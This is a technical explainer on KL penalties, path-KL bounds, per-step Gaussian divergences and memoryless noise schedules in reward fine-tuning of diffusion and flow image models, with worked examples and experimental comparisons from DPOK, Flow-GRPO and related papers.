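# KL regularization and early stopping in reward fine-tuning of diffusion and flow models

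## How diffusion models are tuned on a reward, and why they are held near the base model

Reward fine-tuning is a second stage of training for image and video generators. A developer adjusts the weights of a pretrained generator, the base model, so that its outputs score higher on an automatic measure. The measure might be a prediction of how much people will like a picture, or a check that the picture contains the four giraffes specified in the prompt. It is a proxy reward because it stands in for the quality the developer wants.

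If training goes on long enough, the score often keeps rising while the pictures get worse or all come out alike. Researchers call this reward hacking or overoptimization. Most remedies hold the tuned model near the base model, and researchers usually measure the difference between the two with the KL divergence. For distributions p and q, KL(p‖q) is the average of log(p/q) over samples from p. It is zero only when p and q agree, and it grows when p often produces what q rarely does.

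### Sampling in steps

Diffusion and flow models turn noise into an image gradually. During pretraining, developers mix a clean image $x_0$ with Gaussian noise $x_1$ and train a network to undo the mixing. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Flow-GRPO*, give the recipe that most recent image generators use:

$$x_t = (1-t)\,x_0 + t\,x_1$$

Here t = 1 is pure noise and t = 0 is the image. The network receives the mixture $x_t$, the time t and the prompt, and it predicts the velocity $v = x_1 - x_0$, which points from the image to the noise. Older diffusion models such as Stable Diffusion 1.x predict the noise instead. Under the mixing rule above, the two predictions carry the same information, since $x_t + (1-t)v$ is the noise and $x_t - tv$ is the image. Either prediction is an average over all the images that could lie beneath the noise. Near t = 1 that average is blurry, so the sampler takes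 many small steps rather than one large one.

A deterministic sampler follows an ordinary differential equation (ODE), $dx_t/dt = v_\theta(x_t, t)$, from t = 1 down to t = 0. In practice it follows the path in short straight steps, a method called Euler integration, which *OP-GRPO* (2026) gives as the common choice. Only the starting noise is random, so the same seed always yields the same image.

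A stochastic sampler follows a stochastic differential equation (SDE) and adds fresh Gaussian noise at every step, so one starting point can lead to many images. Liu and colleagues show how to add such noise to a flow model and correct each step for it, so that the distribution of half-finished images at every t stays the same as under the ODE. In theory, switching to the SDE therefore leaves the base model's output distribution unchanged. It also makes the probability of each step computable, because the next state is drawn from a Gaussian whose mean comes from the network and whose variance comes from the sampler.

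Two further techniques turn up in nearly every experiment. Classifier-free guidance (CFG) runs the network with the prompt and without it, then extrapolates from the second prediction through the first:

$$\tilde\epsilon = \epsilon_{\text{no prompt}} + w\,(\epsilon_{\text{prompt}} - \epsilon_{\text{no prompt}})$$

With w = 1 there is no guidance; typical values are between 5 and 7.5. Guidance gives sharper pictures that fit the prompt better, but the sampler then no longer follows the distribution of either prediction, which complicates any divergence measured on it. Guidance can also disrupt training. In *Training Diffusion Models with Reinforcement Learning*, Black, Janner and colleagues (2023) tuned only the prompt-conditioned prediction in one of their baselines, and performance fell quickly after the first round. They suspected that the guidance weight no longer suited the changed model,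 and fixed the problem by training on the guided prediction.

LoRA (low-rank adaptation) freezes the base model's weights and trains a small correction to them. For a 1,000-by-1,000 weight matrix, a rank-8 correction is the product of a 1,000-by-8 matrix and an 8-by-1,000 matrix, so training adjusts 16,000 numbers instead of a million. Switching off the correction recovers the base model at any time.

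### Three ways to train on a reward

*A Survey of Flow Matching in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes two ways to tune a flow model on a reward, which are approximating a policy gradient and differentiating through the sampler. A third way is to train with a preference loss, which doesn't require a reward model.

Policy-gradient methods treat denoising as a sequence of decisions. In DDPO, introduced by Black and colleagues, the state is the prompt, the time and the current noisy image, the action is the next, slightly cleaner image, and the reward arrives only when the image is complete. Training raises the probability of steps that led to a high score and lowers the probability of steps that led to a low one. The reward can be a black box, such as file size after JPEG compression, because the method needs only its value. DDPO requires a lot of sampling. Each iteration draws 256 images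 at 50 denoising steps each, or 12,800 steps before any weight changes. Fan, Watkins and colleagues (2023), in *DPOK*, developed a similar algorithm at the same time and added a KL penalty, because a model tuned on the reward alone may overfit to it and lose skills that the base model had. GRPO, originally used for language models, draws a group of images for one prompt and replaces each raw reward with its difference from the group's mean, divided by the group's standard deviation. Liu and colleagues brought it to flow models in 2025, and Liu, He and Li (2026), in *Advances in GRPO for Generation Models*, count more than 200 papers in that line of work since the middle of that year.

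DDPO and GRPO also clip their updates, which limits how far each round of training moves the model from the previous iterate. Clipping does not keep the model near the base model, because many small updates can add up to an arbitrarily large change.

Most learned rewards are neural networks, so backpropagation methods can differentiate the score with respect to the finished image and carry the gradient back through the denoising steps to find how each weight should change. This makes far better use of each sample than a policy gradient does, but it needs memory to store the intermediate results of every step it differentiates through. Fan and colleagues chose policy gradients partly for this reason. The two best-known backpropagation methods, ReFL and DRaFT, save memory by differentiating through fewer steps. *Elucidating Optimal Reward-Diversity Tradeoffs in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models*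 (Jena, Taghibakhshi and colleagues, 2024) describes ReFL as taking the gradient at a single step, chosen at random from the middle of the chain, and DRaFT as taking it through only the last few steps, with LoRA to save more memory. The paper's own experiments use the shortest version, which differentiates through the last step alone.

Preference losses use pairs of images generated for the same prompt, with a label for which one a person preferred. Diffusion-DPO, the standard example, trains the model to favour the preferred image over the rejected one by more than a frozen reference model does. It needs no separate reward model and usually generates no new images during training. Because the loss includes the reference model, it already contains a form of KL penalty.

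### What the scores miss

The oldest of the common proxy rewards is the LAION aesthetic predictor, a linear model on CLIP image features that was fitted to 176,000 human ratings and does not use the prompt. Its highest-rated images are mostly artwork, and when Black and colleagues trained Stable Diffusion 1.4 on it, the outputs shifted from naturalistic pictures to artistic drawings. ImageReward, PickScore and HPSv2 are vision-language models that do use the prompt. They are fine-tuned on human comparisons of images and combine style, quality and fidelity to the prompt into one number. According to Jena and colleagues, such models reach at most 65–70% accuracy on held-out human choices, where chance is 50%. Some of the errors must come from people disagreeing with one another, but a score this noisy can still often be wrong.

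Rule-based rewards are narrower and more exact. The GenEval benchmark uses an object detector to check counts, colours and positions. A text-reading reward compares the letters in the picture with the letters requested and subtracts a fraction of the score for each edit needed to make them match. Neither measures other aspects of image quality.

Diversity needs its own measures, and each has a blind spot:

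- Fréchet Inception distance (FID) compares the mean and covariance of image features between two sets of pictures. It treats the features as Gaussian, and it rises both when variety shrinks and when the whole set merely shifts in style, so a high value does not tell the two apart.
- Recall, measured against the base model, is the share of the base model's images that fall close to some image from the tuned model. It responds to missing kinds of picture, but a wholesale change of style lowers it too.
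- Pairwise DreamSim distance is the average distance between images made from one prompt with different seeds, under a similarity metric trained on human judgements. It needs no reference set. An assortment of different failures, however, scores as well as an assortment of good pictures.

Jena and colleagues add a spectral distance, which compares only the spread of the features along their principal axes. A deliberate change of style therefore does not increase the distance, but neither does a change to unrelated pictures with the same spread, so the measure is meaningful only alongside a quality score.

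### The collapse lemma

Jena and colleagues give a short proof that diversity must vanish if nothing restrains the optimization. They consider one prompt and assume the model can represent any distribution p over images. The expected reward is then the average of the images' scores, weighted by p. Moving probability from a lower-scoring image to the top-scoring one always raises this average, so the optimum puts all its mass on the top-scoring image, and the model produces the same picture for every seed. The objective contains no term that rewards variety, so any variety has to come from a penalty or some other restraint.

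The proof concerns the optimum over all distributions, which a real network trained for a few hours with LoRA may never reach, although Jena and colleagues do observe severe loss of diversity in practice. The proof also requires that only a small set of images tie for the highest score, because any mixture of tied images is optimal. This assumption is reasonable for PickScore but fails for a text-reading reward with a maximum of 1, since signs in many different styles can all be spelled correctly and score 1.

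Jena and colleagues conclude from the lemma that reward hacking is not due to deficient rewards, whereas the DRaFT paper had said that it was. They disagree largely because they define the term differently. Jena and colleagues use "reward hacking" for a model that produces only a small subset of images, and their proof of this holds even with a perfect reward, since some image still scores highest. Other authors use the term for exploiting a faulty score. For example, Black and colleagues used a vision-language model to reward their model for drawing the right number of animals, and their model learned to write the number in the image instead. One picture shows eight turtles under the words "sixx ttutttas". The lemma does not predict this failure, which could occur even if the model's layouts remained endlessly varied.

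*Flow-GRPO* shows the two failures occurring separately. When Liu and colleagues trained Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium on GenEval without a KL penalty, a held-out rating of image quality (DeQA) dropped from 4.07 to 2.77. When they trained on PickScore without the penalty, the quality ratings held up, but different seeds gave nearly identical pictures. Only this loss of diversity looks like the lemma's collapse. The good ratings in the PickScore run are weak evidence that quality survived because, as *Flow-GRPO* notes, PickScore probably overlaps with the metrics used to measure quality.

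### The reward-tilted distribution

A KL penalty changes the optimum itself. For a given prompt, let $p_{\text{base}}$ be the base model's distribution over images, r the reward and β the KL coefficient. The objective becomes

$$\mathbb{E}_{p}[r(x)] - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,p_{\text{base}})$$

Now define a new distribution by reweighting the base model:

$$p^*(x) = \frac{1}{Z}\,p_{\text{base}}(x)\,e^{r(x)/\beta}, \qquad Z = \mathbb{E}_{p_{\text{base}}}\!\left[e^{r(x)/\beta}\right]$$

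Taking logarithms gives $r(x) = \beta\log(p^*(x)/p_{\text{base}}(x)) + \beta\log Z$. Substitute this into the objective, and the terms in $p_{\text{base}}$ cancel:

$$\beta\log Z - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,p^*)$$

The first term does not depend on p, and the second is never positive and reaches zero only at p = p*, so the reward-tilted distribution p* is the unique optimum. Anil, Haque and colleagues (2025) get the same result with Lagrange multipliers in *Fine-Tuning Diffusion Models via Intermediate Distribution Shaping* (their alpha is β here), and *Stitched Value Model for Diffusion Alignment* (2026) treats p* with β = 1 as the standard formal target of alignment. In practice, training only approximates p*. The KL divergence between distributions of final images has no closed form for a diffusion model, so methods such as DPOK penalize an upper bound, the KL divergence between distributions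 of whole sampling paths.

To see what β does, suppose that for some prompt the base model makes photographs with probability 0.9 and paintings with probability 0.1, and that the reward is 0 for photographs and 1 for paintings. The tilt multiplies the weight of paintings by $e^{1/\beta}$.

| β | Weight of photographs | Weight of paintings | Probability of a painting |
|---|---|---|---|
| no tuning | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.10 |
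| 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.1 × 7.39 = 0.739 | 0.45 |
| 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.1 × 22,026 = 2,203 | 0.9996 |

Anil and colleagues recall that rejection sampling gives the same numbers. The sampler draws images from the base model, keeps every painting, and keeps each photograph with probability $e^{-1/\beta}$. At β = 0.5, it keeps about one photograph in seven, and paintings make up 45% of the images kept.

Images with equal rewards keep their relative frequencies from the base model for any β > 0, so the paintings are as varied as before even at β = 0.1, where photographs have almost disappeared. Without the penalty, every mixture of paintings would be equally good, including one that repeats a single painting. With a continuous score such as PickScore, hardly any two images tie, so lowering β gradually narrows the distribution toward the top-scoring image. The collapse described in the lemma is the limit as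 β goes to zero.

All of this holds whether or not the reward is accurate. If we write the proxy reward as r = q + e, where q is the true quality and e is the error, the tilt becomes $e^{q/\beta}\,e^{e/\beta}$, so the error enters the exponent along with the quality. If the paintings in the example are no better than the photographs, the exact solution to the tuning problem at β = 0.5 raises the share of overrated images from 10% to 45%.

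When β is small, even errors that are rare in the base model can become common at the optimum. If the base model produces an artefact once in a million images and the scorer overrates it by one point relative to everything else, the optimum contains it in about 2% of images at β = 0.1 and 99.8% at β = 0.05.

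## Computing the KL divergence step by step along the sampling path

For a language model, the log-probability of a text is the sum of the log-probabilities of its tokens, so a developer can estimate a KL penalty from numbers that the network already outputs. A finished image has no such sum. Many sampling paths can lead to the same picture, and its probability density is an integral over all of them:

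$$p_\theta(x_0) = \int p_\theta(x_0, x_{dt}, \ldots, x_1)\; dx_{dt}\cdots dx_1$$

Each intermediate state has thousands of coordinates and the integral has no closed form, so DPOK penalizes the KL divergence over the whole path instead.

### The path KL bound

The density of a whole path is easy to compute, because it is the density of the starting noise multiplied by the density of each step. Take the log-ratio of two such products, one for the tuned model and one for the base model. Both samplers start from the same Gaussian noise, so that factor cancels and a sum over steps remains. Averaging the sum over paths τ from the tuned model gives the path KL:

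$$\mathrm{KL}(p_\theta(\tau)\,\|\,p_{\text{base}}(\tau)) = \sum_t \mathbb{E}_{x_t\sim p_\theta}\Big[\mathrm{KL}\big(p_\theta(x_{t-dt}\mid x_t)\,\|\,p_{\text{base}}(x_{t-dt}\mid x_t)\big)\Big]$$

*PRDP* (2024), a paper on large-scale reward tuning, splits the same quantity at the other end of the path:

$$\mathrm{KL}(p_\theta(\tau)\,\|\,p_{\text{base}}(\tau)) = \mathrm{KL}(p_\theta(x_0)\,\|\,p_{\text{base}}(x_0)) + \mathbb{E}_{x_0\sim p_\theta}\Big[\mathrm{KL}\big(p_\theta(\tau\mid x_0)\,\|\,p_{\text{base}}(\tau\mid x_0)\big)\Big]$$

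A KL divergence is never negative, so the path KL is at least as large as the image-level KL. This is a case of the data-processing inequality. Discarding part of the data, here the intermediate states, can never make two distributions easier to tell apart.

The bound can be very loose. Suppose that a picture is a single number and that the sampler takes one step, from standard Gaussian noise $x_1$ to $x_0 = 0.8x_1 + 0.6\epsilon$. The output is again a standard Gaussian, since 0.64 + 0.36 = 1. If tuning flips the sign of the 0.8, the output distribution stays the same and the image-level KL is zero, but the path KL is about 3.6. The tuned model makes the same pictures from different seeds, and a path penalty penalizes this change. Passaro, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Distribution-Based Regularization for Reward Fine-Tuning Diffusion and Flow Models*, criticize path penalties because they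 restrain the sampling dynamics, whereas developers care about the images.

The gap is zero at the ideal optimum. The reward depends only on the final image, so changing the distribution of paths that lead to a given image adds to the path KL without increasing the reward. Passaro and colleagues show that the best process therefore keeps the base model's distribution of paths for each image and changes only how often each image appears. This result assumes that the process can change anything, including the distribution of its starting noise, but a real sampler must start from the same Gaussian as the base model, which causes the initial-noise bias.

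### The divergence between two Gaussian steps

Each step of a stochastic sampler is a Gaussian draw, with a standard deviation s that is the same for both models. Write d for the difference between the tuned and base means, $\mu_\theta - \mu_{\text{base}}$. A draw from the tuned model is $x = \mu_\theta + s\epsilon$ with standard Gaussian ε, and the log-ratio of the two densities at x is

$$\frac{\|x-\mu_{\text{base}}\|^2 - \|x-\mu_\theta\|^2}{2s^2} = \frac{\|d + s\epsilon\|^2 - \|s\epsilon\|^2}{2s^2} = \frac{\|d\|^2}{2s^2} + \frac{\epsilon\cdot d}{s}$$

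Since ε averages to zero, the KL divergence of the step is $\|d\|^2/(2s^2)$. Computing it takes one extra run of the base network on the same noisy state. With LoRA, this run needs no second copy of the model.

For older diffusion models, which predict noise, the classic sampler counts steps k from T (pure noise) down to 0. Let $\alpha_k$ be the share of the signal's variance that survives noising step k, and $\bar\alpha_k$ the product of these shares up to k. The mean of the denoising step is

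$$\mu = \frac{1}{\sqrt{\alpha_k}}\left(x_k - \frac{1-\alpha_k}{\sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_k}}\,\epsilon_\theta\right)$$

Only $\epsilon_\theta$ differs between the two models. With the common choice $s^2 = 1-\alpha_k$, the divergence is

$$D_k = \frac{1-\alpha_k}{2\,\alpha_k\,(1-\bar\alpha_k)}\;\|\epsilon_\theta - \epsilon_{\text{base}}\|^2$$

At the last step before the image, $\bar\alpha_k$ equals $\alpha_k$ and the weight is about one half. At the noisiest step, $\bar\alpha_k$ is close to zero, and if that step replaces 2% of the variance, the weight is about 0.01. *Stochastic Control for Fine-tuning Diffusion Models* (2024) writes the same divergence as a squared distance from the pretrained score, which is the noise prediction up to a known factor, and notes that it resembles the pretraining loss.

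For flow models, Liu and colleagues use a step with mean and standard deviation

$$\mu = x_t - dt\left[v_\theta + \frac{\sigma_t^2}{2t}\big(x_t + (1-t)v_\theta\big)\right], \qquad s = \sigma_t\sqrt{dt}$$

The second part of the bracket removes some of the predicted noise to make room for the fresh noise. Collecting the terms in $v_\theta$, a velocity difference Δv shifts the mean by $dt\,(1 + \sigma_t^2(1-t)/2t)\,\Delta v$. Squaring this and dividing by $2s^2$ gives

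$$D = \frac{dt}{2}\left(\frac{\sigma_t(1-t)}{2t} + \frac{1}{\sigma_t}\right)^2 \|\Delta v\|^2$$

Their noise schedule is $\sigma_t = a\sqrt{t/(1-t)}$ with a = 0.7, and they train with ten steps. Substituting the schedule simplifies the formula:

$$D = \frac{dt}{2}\left(\frac{a}{2}+\frac{1}{a}\right)^2 \frac{1-t}{t}\;\|\Delta v\|^2$$

The table below lists the weights for equal steps of dt = 0.1. The last two columns express the same divergence in terms of the predicted noise, $x_t + (1-t)v$, and the predicted image, $x_t - tv$.

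| t | Weight on squared velocity difference | Weight on squared noise difference | Weight on squared image difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.018 | 1.76 | 0.022 |
| 0.5 | 0.16 | 0.63 | 0.63 |
| 0.1 | 1.42 | 1.76 | 142 |

Under this schedule, the same velocity error adds 81 times more to the path KL at t = 0.1, near the image, than at t = 0.9, near the noise. The error shifts the mean by the same amount at every step, but the standard deviation of the fresh noise falls from 0.66 at t = 0.9 to 0.074 at t = 0.1, and a shift is easier to detect against less noise. The noisier steps mostly determine a picture's layout and the later ones its texture, so the path KL should penalize rearranging objects less than altering fine detail.

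The factor of 81 applies only to errors in velocity. An error of a given size in the predicted noise adds the same amount to the KL divergence at t = 0.9 and t = 0.1, while an error of a given size in the predicted image adds about 6,600 times more at t = 0.1 than at t = 0.9.

The weights also depend on how much noise the sampler adds. The factor $(a/2 + 1/a)^2$ is 3.2 at a = 0.7 and 101 at a = 0.1, where the sampler adds less noise, so the same change to the network gives a path KL 32 times larger. A KL coefficient tuned at one noise level therefore does not carry over to another.

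### Shortcuts that change the penalty

Many methods drop the weights. According to Passaro and colleagues, the usual substitute for the KL term is the plain squared difference between the two models' velocities, averaged over t. A method's code can also differ from its published formula. Fan and colleagues write the full per-step divergence in their objective, but according to *DLPO* (2024), a paper on tuning text-to-speech models, their code uses the plain distance between the two noise predictions. The DiffusionNFT paper (2026) has no penalty toward the base model, but the method's public code includes a small one.

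Relative to the path KL, an unweighted penalty on velocities penalizes differences 81 times more strongly at t = 0.9 than at t = 0.1. On a ten-step grid, no weight exceeds 1.42, so the path KL is still at most 1.42 times the summed squared velocity differences. But the path KL is itself only an upper bound on the KL between the final sample distributions, and this bound is looser. The optimum is also no longer the reward-tilted distribution, so β loses its exact meaning. An unweighted penalty on noise predictions would stay much closer to the path KL under this sampler, since the weights in the noise-prediction column vary by less than a factor of three across the range shown.

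Some newer methods also change where they compare the two networks, using finished images with added noise instead of points along the sampler's own path. One of these, RAM (reinforce adjoint matching, 2026), weights both its reward term and its penalty by 2t, so the weight falls toward the image, while the weight in the path KL rises.

The cruder penalty does not clearly work worse. Passaro and colleagues compared methods on Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium at the point where each reached a GenEval score of 0.95. Flow-GRPO, whose published objective contains the closed-form divergence, had a Fréchet distance of 114 from the base model's images and a DreamSim diversity of 0.155. RAM, which uses the cruder penalty with a coefficient of 3, had 113 and 0.184. The comparison shows that a crude penalty can accompany a decent result, but it cannot isolate the effect of the weights, because the two methods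 differ in much more than their penalties and the Flow-GRPO figures come from a single checkpoint.

Another shortcut is to average over the coordinates of the image instead of summing over them, as the Gaussian formula does. Stable Diffusion 1.5 works on a compressed image of 64 × 64 × 4 = 16,384 numbers, so using the mean divides the penalty by 16,384, and a nominal β of 0.01 becomes an actual β of about 0.0000006. The penalty's gradient keeps its direction, and a developer can compensate by raising β. But averaging makes coefficients harder to compare between papers, or between models with images of different sizes. This may partly explain Jena and colleagues' report that the same coefficient leads to widely different results on different architectures. Averaging over steps is harmless in the objective of Liu and colleagues, because they also divide the reward term by the number of steps.

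When DRaFT-style methods truncate backpropagation, a KL penalty computed only on the last few steps, which carry the reward gradient, omits the terms for earlier steps and is no longer an upper bound. The omitted terms matter because every step uses the same weights, so an update driven by the end of the path also changes the network's behaviour at the start. If the velocity difference is equal at t = 0.9, 0.8 and so on down to 0.1, the last of these steps contributes 47% of the path KL, and a penalty on that step alone would miss the other 53%.

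### Samplers that add no noise

As s goes to zero, $\|d\|^2/(2s^2)$ goes to infinity whenever the means differ. A deterministic sampler sends each state to a single next state, so if two such samplers differ at a state, neither can produce the other's path from there.

The image-level KL can stay small in the same situation. Suppose the base sampler outputs its starting noise unchanged and the tuned sampler adds 0.1 to it. In one dimension, the image-level KL is 0.1²/2 = 0.005, while the path KL is infinite. The inequality still holds, but an infinite upper bound is useless. One can in principle compute the image density of an ODE sampler by tracking how the flow stretches and compresses volume, but Liu and colleagues rule this out for training because it takes too much computation. They train with the SDE instead, which makes every per-step divergence finite and provides varied images for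 the policy gradient.

Individual steps can still have zero or infinite noise. *Flow-DPPO* (Ping, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) describes Coefficients-Preserving Sampling, an alternative SDE sampler that adds noise in proportion to the time at which a step ends. The last step ends at t = 0, so it adds no noise and a developer must leave it out of the sum. The smaller of the two standard noise settings in the classic diffusion sampler has the same effect. In the schedule of Liu and colleagues, $\sigma_t$ is infinite at the start of sampling, t = 1, so the program must substitute a finite value.

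Strictly speaking, the path KL that Liu and colleagues compute bounds the change only in images sampled with their ten-step SDE. With this sampler, even the base model's images show colour drift and blurred detail, and the paper illustrates training progress with a 40-step ODE instead. The SDE matches the ODE's distribution because of an identity between the velocity and the slope of the log-density, which holds for a well-pretrained flow model. Reward tuning changes the velocity without enforcing this identity, so the tuned model's ODE and SDE may produce different images.

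### Exact values and sampled estimates

A developer can also estimate a step's divergence from the sampled log-ratio. This estimate is correct on average but very noisy. If the true divergence is D, the noise term $\epsilon\cdot d/s$ has a standard deviation of $\sqrt{2D}$. For D = 0.01 this is 0.14, fourteen times D. A single estimate is negative 47% of the time, and getting within 10% of the true value takes about 20,000 draws from the same state. The closed form gives the exact value from two network outputs.

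Ping and colleagues use this advantage for a different purpose, which is to decide which updates to block. PPO-style clipping, which GRPO adopts, stops an update when the probability ratio between the new model and the previous iterate is too far from 1. That ratio contains the same noise, so clipping can block harmless updates and let large ones through. Their method, Flow-DPPO, replaces the ratio test with the exact Gaussian divergence. It blocks an update only if the divergence already exceeds a threshold and the update would move the model further from the previous iterate. Computing the exact divergence takes more work in language models, because it requires a sum over a large vocabulary at every token.

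Like clipping, Flow-DPPO's test measures from the previous iterate, so it cannot replace a KL penalty toward the base model.

### Putting the penalty in the loss or in the reward

Changing the network's weights affects the path KL in two ways. It changes how far the two models disagree at a given noisy state, and it changes which states the sampler visits. The gradient has a term for each:

$$\nabla_\theta \sum_t \mathbb{E}[D_t] = \sum_t \mathbb{E}\big[\nabla_\theta D_t\big] + \sum_t \mathbb{E}\Big[D_t \sum_{u>t}\nabla_\theta \log p_\theta(x_{u-dt}\mid x_u)\Big]$$

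The first sum pulls the fine-tuned model's prediction directly toward the base model's. The second discourages early steps that lead to states where the two models' predictions will later differ.

Fan and colleagues put the divergence in the loss and differentiate each step's divergence with the sampled states held fixed. This omits the gradient term that accounts for how the model's parameters change which states are sampled. They found that the loss worked well without this term and that including it made the computation less efficient. The objective of Liu and colleagues also omits the term, because it evaluates the divergence on paths already sampled from the previous iterate. Neither method follows the exact gradient of the path KL, even when the divergence of each step is exact.

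The alternative is to subtract the penalty from the reward and optimize the result with a policy gradient. If the penalty is the sampled log-ratio of the whole path, this gives both the steering term and the direct pull correctly on average, but with the noise described above. If the penalty is the closed form, the policy gradient recovers the steering term but loses the direct pull, because it treats the reward as a fixed number attached to the path. With a one-step sampler, the closed-form penalty would have no effect, because there is no earlier step to steer.

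*DLPO* tests both placements of the penalty on WaveGrad2, a text-to-speech diffusion model. For the penalty in the reward, it uses the upper bound from Fan and colleagues. If the implementation treats that value as a constant, the method has this gap too.

In GRPO, the placement of the penalty also affects its strength. GRPO divides the reward by the group's standard deviation but does not divide a penalty in the loss, so the same β is stricter, relative to the raw reward, on prompts whose scores vary widely. If the penalty is inside the reward, both are divided by the same number and their balance is the same for every prompt.

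### The DPOK experiment

Fan and colleagues tested the penalty by tuning Stable Diffusion 1.5 with and without it on a single prompt, "A green colored rabbit". They trained LoRA weights to raise the ImageReward score. Training used 20,000 generated images and about 10,000 gradient steps. Their objective multiplies the reward by 10 and the summed divergence by 0.01, which is equivalent to β = 0.001 with an unscaled reward. If *DLPO* is right about the code, even this rescaled β is not comparable with a coefficient on the true path KL.

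They then scored 50 images from each model with ImageReward and the LAION aesthetic predictor. The model tuned with the penalty did well on both. The model tuned without the penalty could produce over-saturated colours and unnatural shapes. The paper shows the scores only in a bar chart and doesn't give the numbers in the text.

This evidence is weak. It covers only one prompt and one coefficient, so it cannot show how the effect varies, and the aesthetic predictor is a poor measure of naturalness because it tends to score artwork highly. Fan and colleagues also did not measure diversity, although a model trained on a single prompt is clearly at risk of collapse.

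They also trained on larger sets of prompts, with a penalty ten times weaker, 50,000 generated images and a learned value function to reduce noise in the policy gradient. On 104 captions from the MS-COCO dataset, ImageReward rose from 0.22 to 0.55 and the aesthetic score from 5.39 to 5.43. On 183 prompts from DrawBench, a benchmark for image generators, ImageReward rose from 0.13 to 0.58 and the aesthetic score from 5.31 to 5.35. The reward rose without a drop in the aesthetic score in both cases, but they did not do matching runs without the penalty, so these results do not show that the penalty was responsible.

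Liu and colleagues provided much better evidence two years later, using the closed-form divergence on Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium. Training on GenEval reached 0.95 with or without the penalty, but the DeQA quality rating was 4.01 with it and 2.77 without it. Training on text rendering reached 92% accuracy and a quality rating of 4.06 with the penalty, compared with 93% and 3.66 without it. The penalized runs took longer to reach the same reward. The benefit that Fan and colleagues saw on one prompt therefore also appeared on a newer model, with different rewards and many prompts.

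Each of those ratings covers a single image, so they cannot detect a loss of diversity. Passaro and colleagues measured diversity across 64 images per prompt and found large losses under penalties of this kind. On GenEval prompts, the base model has a diversity score of 0.302. At a reward of 0.95, the Flow-GRPO checkpoint scored about half that, and the most diverse RAM setting scored 0.184. Some of the loss is legitimate, because the base model fails these prompts more than a third of the time and its mistakes count as diversity. Correcting those mistakes is unlikely to account for all of the loss, because other methods reached the same reward with more diversity.

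Passaro and colleagues built those methods by keeping RAM's velocity penalty and adding a reward term that depends on the generated images themselves. One version raises an image's reward for being far from the tuned model's other images and close to samples from the base model. At a GenEval score of 0.96, this version had a Fréchet distance of 111 from the base model's images and a diversity of 0.196. RAM alone reached that score at only one of the four coefficients tested, with a distance of 120 and a diversity of 0.174. The result shows that the usual penalty can be improved on. However, the added term is not a KL divergence, and RAM's velocity penalty only roughly approximates the path KL, so the result does not show how much of the shortfall comes from penalizing paths instead of images.

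## The initial-noise bias and the memoryless noise schedule

Every sampler draws its starting noise from the same fixed Gaussian, so the optimum under a path penalty is generally not the reward-tilted distribution. *Adjoint Matching* (Domingo-Enrich, Drozdzal and colleagues, 2024) shows that this optimum has an extra factor, called the initial value function bias, and that a memoryless noise schedule removes the factor. Language models do not have this bias because they do not generate text from starting noise.

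### The extra factor in the optimum

When the distribution of the starting noise $x_1$ is fixed, the objective is an average of separate problems, one for each start:

$$\mathbb{E}_{x_1}\Big[\mathbb{E}\big[r(x_0)\mid x_1\big] - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big(p_\theta(\tau\mid x_1)\,\|\,p_{\text{base}}(\tau\mid x_1)\big)\Big]$$

Each problem has the same form as the image-level objective, so its solution is again an exponential tilt. But each start has its own normalizing constant:

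$$p^*(\tau\mid x_1) = \frac{p_{\text{base}}(\tau\mid x_1)\,e^{r(x_0)/\beta}}{Z(x_1)}, \qquad Z(x_1) = \mathbb{E}_{\text{base}}\big[e^{r(x_0)/\beta}\mid x_1\big]$$

The quantity $\beta\log Z(x_1)$ is the value function of the start, the best penalized reward that any tuned process can obtain from it. (Domingo-Enrich and colleagues treat it as a cost, with the opposite sign, and absorb β into the reward.) Averaging over starts gives the distribution of images:

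$$p^*(x_0) = p_{\text{base}}(x_0)\,e^{r(x_0)/\beta}\;\mathbb{E}_{\text{base}}\!\left[\frac{1}{Z(x_1)}\,\Big|\,x_0\right]$$

In the tilted distribution the last factor would be a constant. Here it is smaller for images that tend to come from promising starts.

Suppose starts A and B are equally likely. The base model makes a good image with probability 0.2 from A and 0.8 from B. A good image has a reward of 1, a bad one has a reward of 0, and β = 1. The tilt multiplies the weight of good images by e, so the probability of a good image rises to 0.2e/(0.8 + 0.2e) = 0.40 from A and 0.8e/(0.2 + 0.8e) = 0.92 from B.

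| | Good images from A | Good images from B | Share of starts that are B | Good images overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 0.20 | 0.80 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Optimum with fixed starts | 0.40 | 0.92 | 0.50 | 0.66 |
| Tilted target | 0.40 | 0.92 | 0.64 | 0.73 |

From any given start, the two optima have the same distribution over outputs. They differ only because the tilted target puts more probability on start B, which a sampler with a fixed starting distribution cannot do.

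Lowering β to about 0.69 would raise the overall rate to 0.73, but the mix of images would still be wrong. In the base model, good images from B outnumber good images from A by four to one. The tilted distribution keeps that ratio, because all good images have the same reward. With fixed starts, the ratio falls to 2.3 at β = 1 and to 1.8 at β = 0.69.

If the initial noise determines the image, so that A always gives a bad image and B always a good one, tuning changes nothing for any β > 0, because sending A to a good image would make the path KL infinite. Half of the images are still good after tuning.

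### Memoryless schedules

Domingo-Enrich and colleagues define a sampler as memoryless if its starting noise and its final image are independent under the base model:

$$p_{\text{base}}(x_1, x_0) = p_{\text{base}}(x_1)\,p_{\text{base}}(x_0)$$

Then $Z(x_1)$ is the same for every starting point $x_1$, so the extra factor is constant and the optimum is the tilted distribution.

Their Proposition 1 gives the exact condition on the noise. For the linear mixing rule, with time running from noise at t = 1 to the image at t = 0, write the schedule as

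$$\sigma_t^2 = \frac{2t}{1-t} + \chi(t)$$

The sampler is memoryless if and only if, for every t between 0 and 1,

$$\lim_{u\to 1}\,(1-u)\,\exp\!\left(-\int_t^u \frac{\chi(s)}{2s^2}\,ds\right) = 0$$

The simplest solution is χ = 0, and Domingo-Enrich and colleagues reserve the name "memoryless noise schedule" for this case, $\sigma_t^2 = 2t/(1-t)$. The noise is infinite at the start, where it erases the initial draw, and falls to zero at the image. A sampling step becomes

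$$x_{t-dt} = x_t - dt\left(2v_\theta + \frac{x_t}{1-t}\right) + \sqrt{dt}\;\sigma_t\,\epsilon$$

With this schedule, the sampler exactly reverses a process that gradually scales a finished image down to zero while adding independent noise. The sampler therefore starts from noise that carries no information about the finished image.

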